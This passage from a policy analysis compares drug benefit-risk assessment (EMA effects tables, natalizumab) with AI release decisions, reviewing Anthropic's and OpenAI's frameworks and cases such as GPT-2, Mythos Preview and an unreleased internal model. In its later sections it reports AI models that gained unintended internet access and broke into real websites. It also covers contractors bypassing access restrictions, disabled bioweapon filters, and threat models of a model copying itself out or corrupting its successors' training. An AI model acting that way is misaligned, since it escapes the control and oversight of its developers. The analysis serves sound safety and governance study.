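5. Trade-offs: judge the balance between the effects.
6. Uncertainty: ask how doubts about the evidence change that balance.
7. Risk tolerance: consider how much risk is acceptable for this product.
8. Linked decisions: check for consistency with past and future decisions.

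The fourth step produces the effects table, which lists the key effects with their units, results and remaining doubts. Kouroumalis (2017), in *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*, shows the first one the agency published, for the cancer drug lenvatinib. These are some of its rows:

| Effect | Placebo | Lenvatinib | Assessors' comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 3.6 months | 18.3 months | Consistent and significant effect |
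| Median time until death from any cause | Not estimable | Not estimable | Confounded by patients changing treatment |
| Severe high blood pressure | 3.8% | 42.9% | A larger group of patients supports the link |
| Deaths related to treatment | 0% | 2.3% | Uncertain because the numbers are low |

A reader can see that the drug delayed the cancer's progression by more than a year, that no one had yet shown that it extended life, and that about six of the 261 patients on the drug died from the treatment. A single score would hide the lack of evidence on survival.

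The EMA piloted the table from January 2013 to May 2014. On a scale from −2 to 2, users gave it 1.1 for clarity and 1.0 for helpfulness, but only 0.4 for avoiding oversimplification. Some complained that it added work, and others objected that each assessor could choose which effects to include. The agency still made the table a standard part of its reports in 2015.

Kouroumalis also reports that some tables counted the same benefit twice. In one table for an arthritis drug, 28.9% of treated patients were in remission, against 15.0% of the comparison group. The next row gave the share with low disease activity, 43.8% against 28.6%, which already includes everyone in remission. Only 1.3 points of the second row's 15.2-point gain were therefore new. A release committee could make the same mistake by listing "faster repairs" and "fewer break-ins" as separate benefits.

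Assessors using the EMA (2025) template are asked to quantify trade-offs "if possible", by considering the size, likelihood and relative importance of each effect. Two lead assessors first write their views separately, which may limit the influence of one person's enthusiasm.

The template also covers conditional authorisation, an approval on incomplete data for serious diseases or emergencies. The balance of benefits and risks must already be positive, the company must be likely to supply the missing data, and the drug must meet an unmet need. The benefit of having the drug immediately must outweigh the risk from the missing data. The company has to complete specified studies by set dates. A regulator could apply similar terms to guarded general access, but it would have much less power to enforce them once a developer had published a model's weights.

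### What assessors thought of weighted scores

The most direct trial of weighted scores took place at five national agencies, in France, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. According to EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011), each agency picked a drug under review, and four to six people spent a day building a multi-criteria model of it. The exercise had no effect on the official assessment.

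Nineteen participants filled in a questionnaire about their agency's usual process beforehand and about the modelling afterwards. On average they rated the modelling higher on all 20 questions, by 1.12 points on a seven-point scale. The biggest gain, 2.95 points, was for how easily they could test different perspectives.

These ratings show that assessors liked the workshops, but not that the workshops improved decisions. The agencies had chosen drugs that seemed suitable for modelling, and the team that ran the sessions also reported the results. Assessors might have given good ratings to a day with a skilled facilitator even without the scores.

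Participants saw the results as total scores and as a chart of the weighted difference between the drug and a comparator on each effect, and they preferred the chart. The EMA team suggests that the chart matched how assessors think, since they start with an expectation and adjust it one effect at a time. This is the closest evidence on whether decision-makers prefer a profile of separate effects to a single score, though the chart depended on weights, as the total scores did.

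The drugs were confidential, so the report illustrates the method with an invented arthritis drug. With 42.7% of the weight on harms, the low dose scores 55, the high dose 50 and the placebo 44. The low dose ranks first for any weight on harms between about 7% and 74%, so assessors who disagreed strongly about how much weight to give safety could still recommend it.

The report also shifts the joint damage figures by one standard deviation against the drug, and the placebo then comes out ahead. This test is too harsh because the standard deviation measures variation between individual patients, which is much larger than the uncertainty about the average.

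In the five real cases, the results seemed to depend mainly on the weights given to harms, likely because companies design trials to measure benefits, which leaves harms less certain. The same is probably true of AI releases, because developers can measure a model's usefulness more easily than rare misuse.

The EMA team concluded that a full model is most useful for difficult or contentious cases, where the balance of benefits and risks could favour either side. The weights also matter most in those cases. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* describes a model of the obesity drug rimonabant in which small changes in the weights changed the preferred treatment. The weights came from a simple survey of the team, so the result is more a warning about poorly founded weights than a finding about the drug.

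Drug companies can find weighting hard too. According to *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products*, one company's staff struggled most with assigning numbers to the importance of benefits and risks. The EMA accepts weighted models but doesn't require them. *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19* attributes the lack of a requirement to open questions about how best to use the models and explain their results.

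### Natalizumab

Natalizumab is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. The FDA approved it in November 2004, based on early results from trials that were still running. Its makers stopped selling it in February 2005, after patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that often kills or disables. It returned in 2006 with strict safety measures. PROTECT, a European research project on the safety of medicines, attributes the return to demand from patients.

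Natalizumab's benefit was large. In *A Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Natalizumab for Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* (2006), Polman and colleagues found that the drug cut relapses by 68% in the first year. Over two years, disability worsened in 17% of patients on the drug and 29% of those on placebo, a difference of about 120 people for every 1,000 treated.

Yousry and colleagues (2006) reviewed 3,116 people who had taken the drug in trials and found three cases of PML. They estimated the risk at about one per 1,000 patients after an average of 18 months, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. In Polman's trial, 627 people received the drug. At a risk of one in 1,000, a trial of that size has a 53% chance of having no cases.

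By these figures, the drug prevented about 120 cases of worsening disability for each case of PML. Someone would have to consider a case of PML more than 120 times as bad as a case of worsening disability to reject the drug on those grounds. PROTECT's *PrOACT-URL Framework* reports that natalizumab also came out ahead of every alternative at the rate of PML known when European regulators reassessed the drug. The weights in PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)* came from patient representatives, who may accept more risk than a regulator would.

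But the average did not show how the risk grew with length of treatment. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, counted 212 cases of PML among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. They separated patients by length of treatment, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and whether a blood test found antibodies to the JC virus, which causes PML.

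| Patients | PML cases per 1,000, months 1 to 24 | PML cases per 1,000, months 25 to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies, no earlier immunosuppressants | 0.56 | 4.6 |
| Antibodies and earlier immunosuppressants | 1.6 | 11.1 |

For patients without antibodies, the estimated risk of PML was 0.09 per 1,000 or less. In the highest-risk group, the drug would prevent only about 11 cases of worsening disability per case of PML in years 3 and 4, assuming the benefit continued at the same rate. A patient could therefore reasonably start the drug and stop after two years.

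Under the US restrictions, only registered doctors and infusion centres could provide natalizumab, and only to enrolled patients. Staff completed a checklist before each infusion, and doctors re-examined patients at fixed intervals. Patients generally took the drug alone, because the two multiple sclerosis patients among the early cases had combined it with another treatment.

Nobody can say how many infections the restrictions prevented, since there was no comparable group of unrestricted patients. Cases of PML continued. But the programme recorded who was taking the drug and for how long, which helped researchers see that the risk rose with time on the drug. In 2011 the label began to list antibody status as a risk factor. Restricted access therefore let researchers learn about the risk while patients still benefited, like "Learn first" in the worked example, and doctors could act on the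 findings.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

| Feature | Natalizumab after 2006 | Hosted AI model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | Randomised trials on patients | Tests of the model, some trials with users | Same as hosted |
| Count of users | Enrolled patients | Accounts | Unknown |
| Stopping supply | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Who suffers the rare harm | Mostly the person treated | Users and strangers | Users and strangers |

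Drug trials measure what happens to people, whereas most AI tests measure what a model does when testers give it a task, which is one step away from real-world harm. Developers can run randomised trials of some benefits, such as better diagnoses, and of how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task, but they can't use a trial to find out how many criminals will attempt one.

Regulators calculated the risk of PML by dividing the number of cases by the number of patients. Both numbers are missing for open-weight models. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and fraud victims rarely know which model the criminal used.

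The comparison between drugs and AI models is weakest on withdrawal. When the makers of natalizumab stopped supplying it, new exposure soon ended. The FDA can approve a drug while some questions remain open because it relies heavily on later corrections, including new warnings, further studies, restrictions and, rarely, withdrawal. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of these tools, so it should need stronger evidence before release than a drug regulator would before approval.

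Drug regulators have some experience with harm to people who never took the medicine. For opioid painkillers, the FDA considers misuse, addiction and overdose among patients and others. For vaccines and drugs against infectious diseases, it considers transmission. So a benefit-risk framework can include third parties. But a regulator can still tighten opioid prescribing, even if it can't recover pills already in circulation.

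Consent is harder to apply to AI releases. A patient taking natalizumab accepts a small risk of PML in return for a personal benefit, but someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack on a hospital never accepted that risk and may have gained nothing from the model.

Rare harms from medicines are also more predictable in total than rare harms from AI releases. If 100,000 patients each have a one-in-1,000 risk, about 100 will fall ill, almost certainly between 70 and 130, and regulators can react after the first few cases. If a single AI release has a one-in-1,000 chance of enabling an epidemic, the first harm regulators see may be the epidemic itself. Attackers can also change their methods to get around an AI safeguard, which was not a problem in the natalizumab programme.

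The drug comparison is therefore most useful for release options that the developer can withdraw. A developer offering restricted or guarded access could enrol higher-risk users, record how long each has had access, and set dates for reviewing the terms. For open weights, the developer can still use the FDA's table as a list of questions, but has to answer them all before release.

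## Release decisions on record

Drug regulators explain their approvals in a standard format, while AI developers mostly write their own rules and choose how much to disclose about each decision. Even so, the public record is large enough to compare two leading companies' rules with their actual decisions.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and named the protections a model would need once it crossed them. Until early 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did.

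Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The introduction to version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

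Opinions of the change differ. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Both points seem fair. A promise that a company would break under pressure has little value, but outsiders have lost a fixed standard for judging what Anthropic does.

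Anthropic has replaced the promise with a Risk Report, published every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires each report to contain a "risk-benefit determination", an explanation of whether and why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

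Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and defends going ahead partly on the ground that the marginal risk from its own models is low. It must then also analyse its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and its own efforts to warn the public. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. This is a sensible precaution, since almost any company can point to a less careful rival. But Anthropic decides when the precaution applies, because it judges both whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument plays a major role.

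The policy doesn't require Anthropic to compare release options. A Risk Report covers many models at once, and only the stricter procedure requires a full analysis of benefits. Anthropic could therefore comply with the policy without considering whether a particular model would do more good if released to vetted users or to the general public.

Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. It revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May (Anthropic, 2026). For automated AI research, one test in version 3.1 was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress in a way that "could lead to even greater acceleration". In version 3.4 the wording is "seems likely to lead", which is harder to meet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, thezvi expects companies to adjust or sidestep a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.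 He argues that they should honour thresholds even then, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, since it had not observed the effect in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

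Anthropic classes models beyond this threshold as "highly capable". It must obtain a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. In version 3.1 it promised to delay development and deployment if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. The delay would last until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition is met. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If he is right, the condition would rarely hold.

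### What the Risk Reports weigh

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them, automated research, and known and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other risks as very low. The risk-benefit determination takes up two sentences in a report of more than 100 pages. Anthropic concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things.

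Anthropic describes the benefits through examples. Nonprofit organisations get discounts of 70% to 75%, more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days, and other developers have adopted some of its safety methods. Anthropic doesn't add these benefits up or weigh them against any harm. The examples also mostly leave out what ordinary customers gain, which may well be the largest benefit.

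The report compares remaining a leading AI company with giving up that position. This may be the right comparison for a founder deciding whether to stay in business, but it can't settle how to release a model. Anthropic could limit one model to vetted users and still keep its position, and the benefits it lists would hardly change.

Anthropic wrote in February that the benefits section "may become more load-bearing if and when risks rise". Six months later it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The benefits section of the August report, as thezvi summarises it, again lists benefits, including support for state safety laws, work on the models' character,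 and openness about risks. Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test. Without a total for the benefits, nobody can tell how much further the risk could rise before the work failed that test.

Anthropic puts more numbers on harms. For an attack with a novel pathogen far worse than COVID-19, the August report has three estimates, which thezvi sets out:

| Step | Estimated probability |
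|---|---|
| A given threat actor attempts to make the weapon | 1% to 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% to 20% |

Multiplying these gives each actor a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. For ten such actors, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range thezvi reports. He thinks even the top figure is too low, partly because large states that expect to succeed attempt such weapons more than 10% of the time, and partly because an estimate this uncertain should leave more room for error.

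A chance per decade is enough to calculate an expected loss for each year and discount it, even without a date for the harm. The report also notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages upwards of hundreds of billions of dollars. A 0.2% yearly chance of something ten times as damaging would double that. The estimate appears to cover the whole danger, not just the part Claude adds. If a new model raised the danger by 1%, it would still add several billion dollars a year in expected damages. A developer could compare that figure with the model's benefits if it estimated those in dollars too.

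The contents list of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* separates reversible misalignment threats from irreversible ones. According to thezvi, the irreversible ones are a model copying itself out of the company's control and a model running hidden inside the company for a long time. This distinction is useful for choosing a release option. However, Anthropic gives its conclusions about both groups in words, not numbers, judging that it is "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from them.

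The August report covers three groups of threats, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the list is not exhaustive. The report omits cyberattacks, although they were why Anthropic restricted its most important model of the year. Thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough to include, but finds the omission odd.

Outside reviewers have had limited means to check these reports. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the February section on automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff and did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively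 lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's account. Anthropic could veto the review or remove passages, but made no redactions. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and in the European code

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests each model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has no test for whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

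OpenAI can release a High model only once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other criteria, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Fraud would not qualify because it builds up steadily and banks and police can partly repair it, so OpenAI has to deal with it under other policies. The framework therefore concentrates on the harms for which withdrawing a model helps least.

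This threshold can rule out options, but it doesn't rank the ones that pass. In the worked example, it might rule out "Open now", but it would give no reason to prefer "Window" to "Restricted". Under the framework's marginal risk provision, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but it has to acknowledge this publicly and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

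OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds controls at an earlier stage. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe. It also requires a review as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, so it no longer treats internal use as the safe default.

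The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues tracks the four priority risks in the European Union's code of practice. The code also requires companies that sign it to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable before they continue developing the model, put it on the market or use it. They set the criteria for this in advance, normally as tiers of capability with a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must act, for example by restricting the model or not releasing it. Because the companies set the tiers themselves, two signatories could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

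### GPT-2

The best-known early case, GPT-2, predates all of these rules. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which could continue a piece of text convincingly, but published only a small version. It could have published everything, as researchers then usually did, or kept the whole model private. It feared fake news articles, impersonation, and cheap spam and phishing, harms that would build up steadily with use rather than occur as a single irreversible catastrophe.

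OpenAI released larger versions as it learned more. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each of the three larger versions.

| Release | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Moving from the second-largest version to the largest raised the score by 0.19, compared with 0.65 for the step before. On this measure, publishing the largest version added little risk once the second largest was available.

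Each stage released weights irreversibly, but the release was small, and OpenAI could stop before the next. The plan resembled "Learn first" in the worked example, with several decisions instead of one. Because of the staging, most outside researchers couldn't study the full model for nine months. Critics also accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, two computer science graduates trained and published a copy of about the same size. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000. From then on, withholding the original delayed only people who didn't know about the copy or found it inferior. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

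### Claude Mythos Preview

*The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not intend to release the model to the public. The company considered a broad release irresponsible because the model was so capable in cybersecurity. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before less careful actors had similar models.

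The feared harm was attacks on unpatched software, which would have come at once. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the security expert Alex Stamos, who feared a time when every ransomware gang could find and exploit flaws at minimal cost. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, one of the partners, said there was "no going back". If they are right, attackers will eventually get these abilities, and a restriction is worthwhile only if defenders use the time it gives them.

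Keeping the model internal would have avoided misuse by outsiders, but it would have left the flaws in other companies' software for somebody else to find. General access would have helped far more defenders, including the small hospitals and utilities that no programme selects, but it would have helped attackers at the same moment. The delay cost Anthropic revenue and kept most users from using its best model for work unrelated to security. thezvi describes a reply to Calvin in which Amodei listed the delay among the choices that had disadvantaged the company.

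A small number of contractors got around the restriction on Mythos Preview by obtaining a key and held unrestricted conversations with the model, as thezvi reports from the August Risk Report. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the key for biological weapons. He worries more that they could have collected the model's answers to train a copy.

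In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms from the same training run. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public behind strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved users. A developer can therefore choose different release options for different abilities of one model. The worked example doesn't allow for this because it assigns one plan to each model.

The June release came 8 to 12 weeks after the April announcement, much less than the 24-week window that *The Oracle's Gambit* found best for Mythos Preview under its main settings, although the less guarded version remained restricted. Thezvi calls the safeguards' biology filters "draconian", and they presumably block some honest biologists along with the few people who might misuse the model.

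Guarded access also depends on the filters being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted eleven months and involved about 50,000 people. The conversations carried a label meant for internal use, so the filters ignored them. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main worry was that there might be other mistakes of the same kind. An outside company with the same fault in its copy of open weights would have had no reason to report it, so hosted access at least made it possible to find and correct the mistake.

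The number of systems protected would be the best evidence of whether this head start worked. Commey also suggests using it to decide when to end a window. A count of flaws found would be easier to publish but less informative.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers now replace their models within months, so withholding a finished model may only delay its benefits. GPT-6.2 Astra was available to the public by November. If it does everything GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, the public went without the improvement over existing models for about two months.

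The difference affects estimates of the benefit. Suppose the withheld model would have been worth 3 units a month more than existing models. A reviewer who assumed it would be useful for two years would estimate the loss at 72 units, while one who expected a replacement in two months would estimate it at 6. The second figure is the relevant one, provided that withholding the model doesn't also delay its replacement.

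The same reasoning applies to the harm. If the successor has the same dangerous abilities and the same safeguards, withholding the earlier model postpones misuse by two months and prevents little of it. If the danger came from a fault specific to GPT-6.1 Astra, and the successor doesn't share it, withholding the model prevents the harm entirely. The delay could also have helped if OpenAI used the two months to improve its safeguards. Withholding a model from the public protects only against harms that come through public access, not against what the model might do inside the company.

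### Models kept inside the company

Anthropic's August report describes a stronger internal model, "Model 2", that the company does not plan to release, according to Axios. Thezvi compares it with two models available to outsiders, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. In a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On a general index of ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, about a month of progress.

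Thezvi infers that Model 2 may be several releases ahead for internal purposes. One of his readers disagrees, because Anthropic described the gain as smaller than its previous big jump even though it had a strong incentive to sound impressive before its stock market listing. The index supports the reader's view, while the research test supports thezvi's. Both results could be accurate if Anthropic trained the model mainly for research.

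When a developer uses a model internally, the benefit goes first to the developer, through faster research, while the feared harm is late and irreversible. Anthropic's policy describes a model that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe by manipulating how its successors are trained or the evidence used to judge their safety. In the near term, the company considers this danger most relevant to AI systems used heavily inside AI companies.

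In November 2026, AI company staff debated the practice. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued that a model should be released to the public before it helps train its successor.

One reason to agree is that many users find rare faults faster than a few employees do. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of a million. If employees hold 200,000 conversations with it, they have about an 18% chance of seeing the fault at least once. In 50 million public conversations, it would appear about 50 times. A developer that found the fault this way could correct it before the model wrote training code or chose data for the next model.

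Anthropic's safety case partly relies on this kind of exposure. The February report cites customer reports and the work of dozens of outside researchers as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had no serious hidden faults. Outsiders can't supply such evidence about a model that never leaves the company. Internal monitoring has also missed problems. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during tests and broke into real websites in three incidents, which the company noticed only in a later review.

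The best reply is that public use is a poor test for the faults that matter most. A customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet doesn't give the model access to its successor's training code, so misbehavior that occurs only with such access wouldn't appear. The public would also use a more restricted version than the one employees may use. Release also causes harm by giving attackers a stronger tool and by letting competitors train on the model's answers, which speeds up the AI race.

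Outside evaluators could provide scrutiny without these harms. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has called for a law that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. The law would also require companies to assess risks before using a new model internally, and would let regulators block that use. Kaplan's proposal to delay a model's work on its successor would add time for these checks.

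The reply is strongest when the main danger is misuse, as it was with Mythos Preview. Requiring Anthropic to publish that model before using it in research would have exposed everyone to attacks in order to find faults. Patel's case is stronger when the main danger is a hidden fault that one model could pass on to the next, especially while outside evaluators have as little access as METR had in October. A compromise would be to let a model help train its successor only after a public release with safeguards or a thorough outside evaluation. Fable 5 shows that such a release is practical even for a very capable model.

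Reports of the last decision on record describe two kinds of delay, which need separate names. On 30 November Amodei published an essay about slowing down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models. Mathur, who gives more detail, describes a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training the next model, from November to January.

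Pausing only release would widen the gap between the company's internal models and the public's, which Patel objects to. Pausing training slows progress on both. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so a six-week pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. In exchange, Anthropic planned to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and strengthen the protection of its weights. That protection matters more when a company keeps its best models to itself, because a thief would get something nobody else can buy. According to thezvi, the August report still excluded nation-state attacks from the threats its security was designed to stop.

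### Why the outcomes are hard to read

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a developer had chosen a different release option. The lack of visible misuse after GPT-2's staged release could mean that the model was never very dangerous, that the staging gave people time to adapt, or that misuse happened and nobody traced it to the model.

An effective precaution also makes it harder to learn whether it was needed. Suppose a developer believes there is a 50% chance that a model would cause a visible disaster if released at once. If the developer releases it at once and nothing happens, it learns that the model was safe. If it first takes a precaution that prevents half of such disasters and nothing happens, the probability that the model was dangerous falls only to 33%. If the precaution always works, the probability stays at 50%, so the developer learns nothing about whether the precaution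 was necessary.

The stated reasons are also hard to verify. A company that restricts a powerful model may fear misuse, but it may also lack the computers to serve everyone, want to keep the model from rivals, or enjoy the publicity. Amodei noted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's costly choices. Thezvi doesn't believe any of them was a scheme, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several cases. GovAI observes that even the new Risk Reports rely largely on self-reporting.

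The recorded cases are probably not typical. A company has good reason to announce that it held back a dangerous model, but much less reason to announce that it nearly held one back and then released it. A count of well-known cautious decisions therefore can't show how often developers are cautious.

Some of this would be easier to judge if developers reviewed their past decisions. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, each Risk Report must discuss how the company decided to use certain models internally since the last report, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given new information. The requirement doesn't cover decisions to withhold a model from the public, so Anthropic doesn't have to review its choice about Model 2 in this way.
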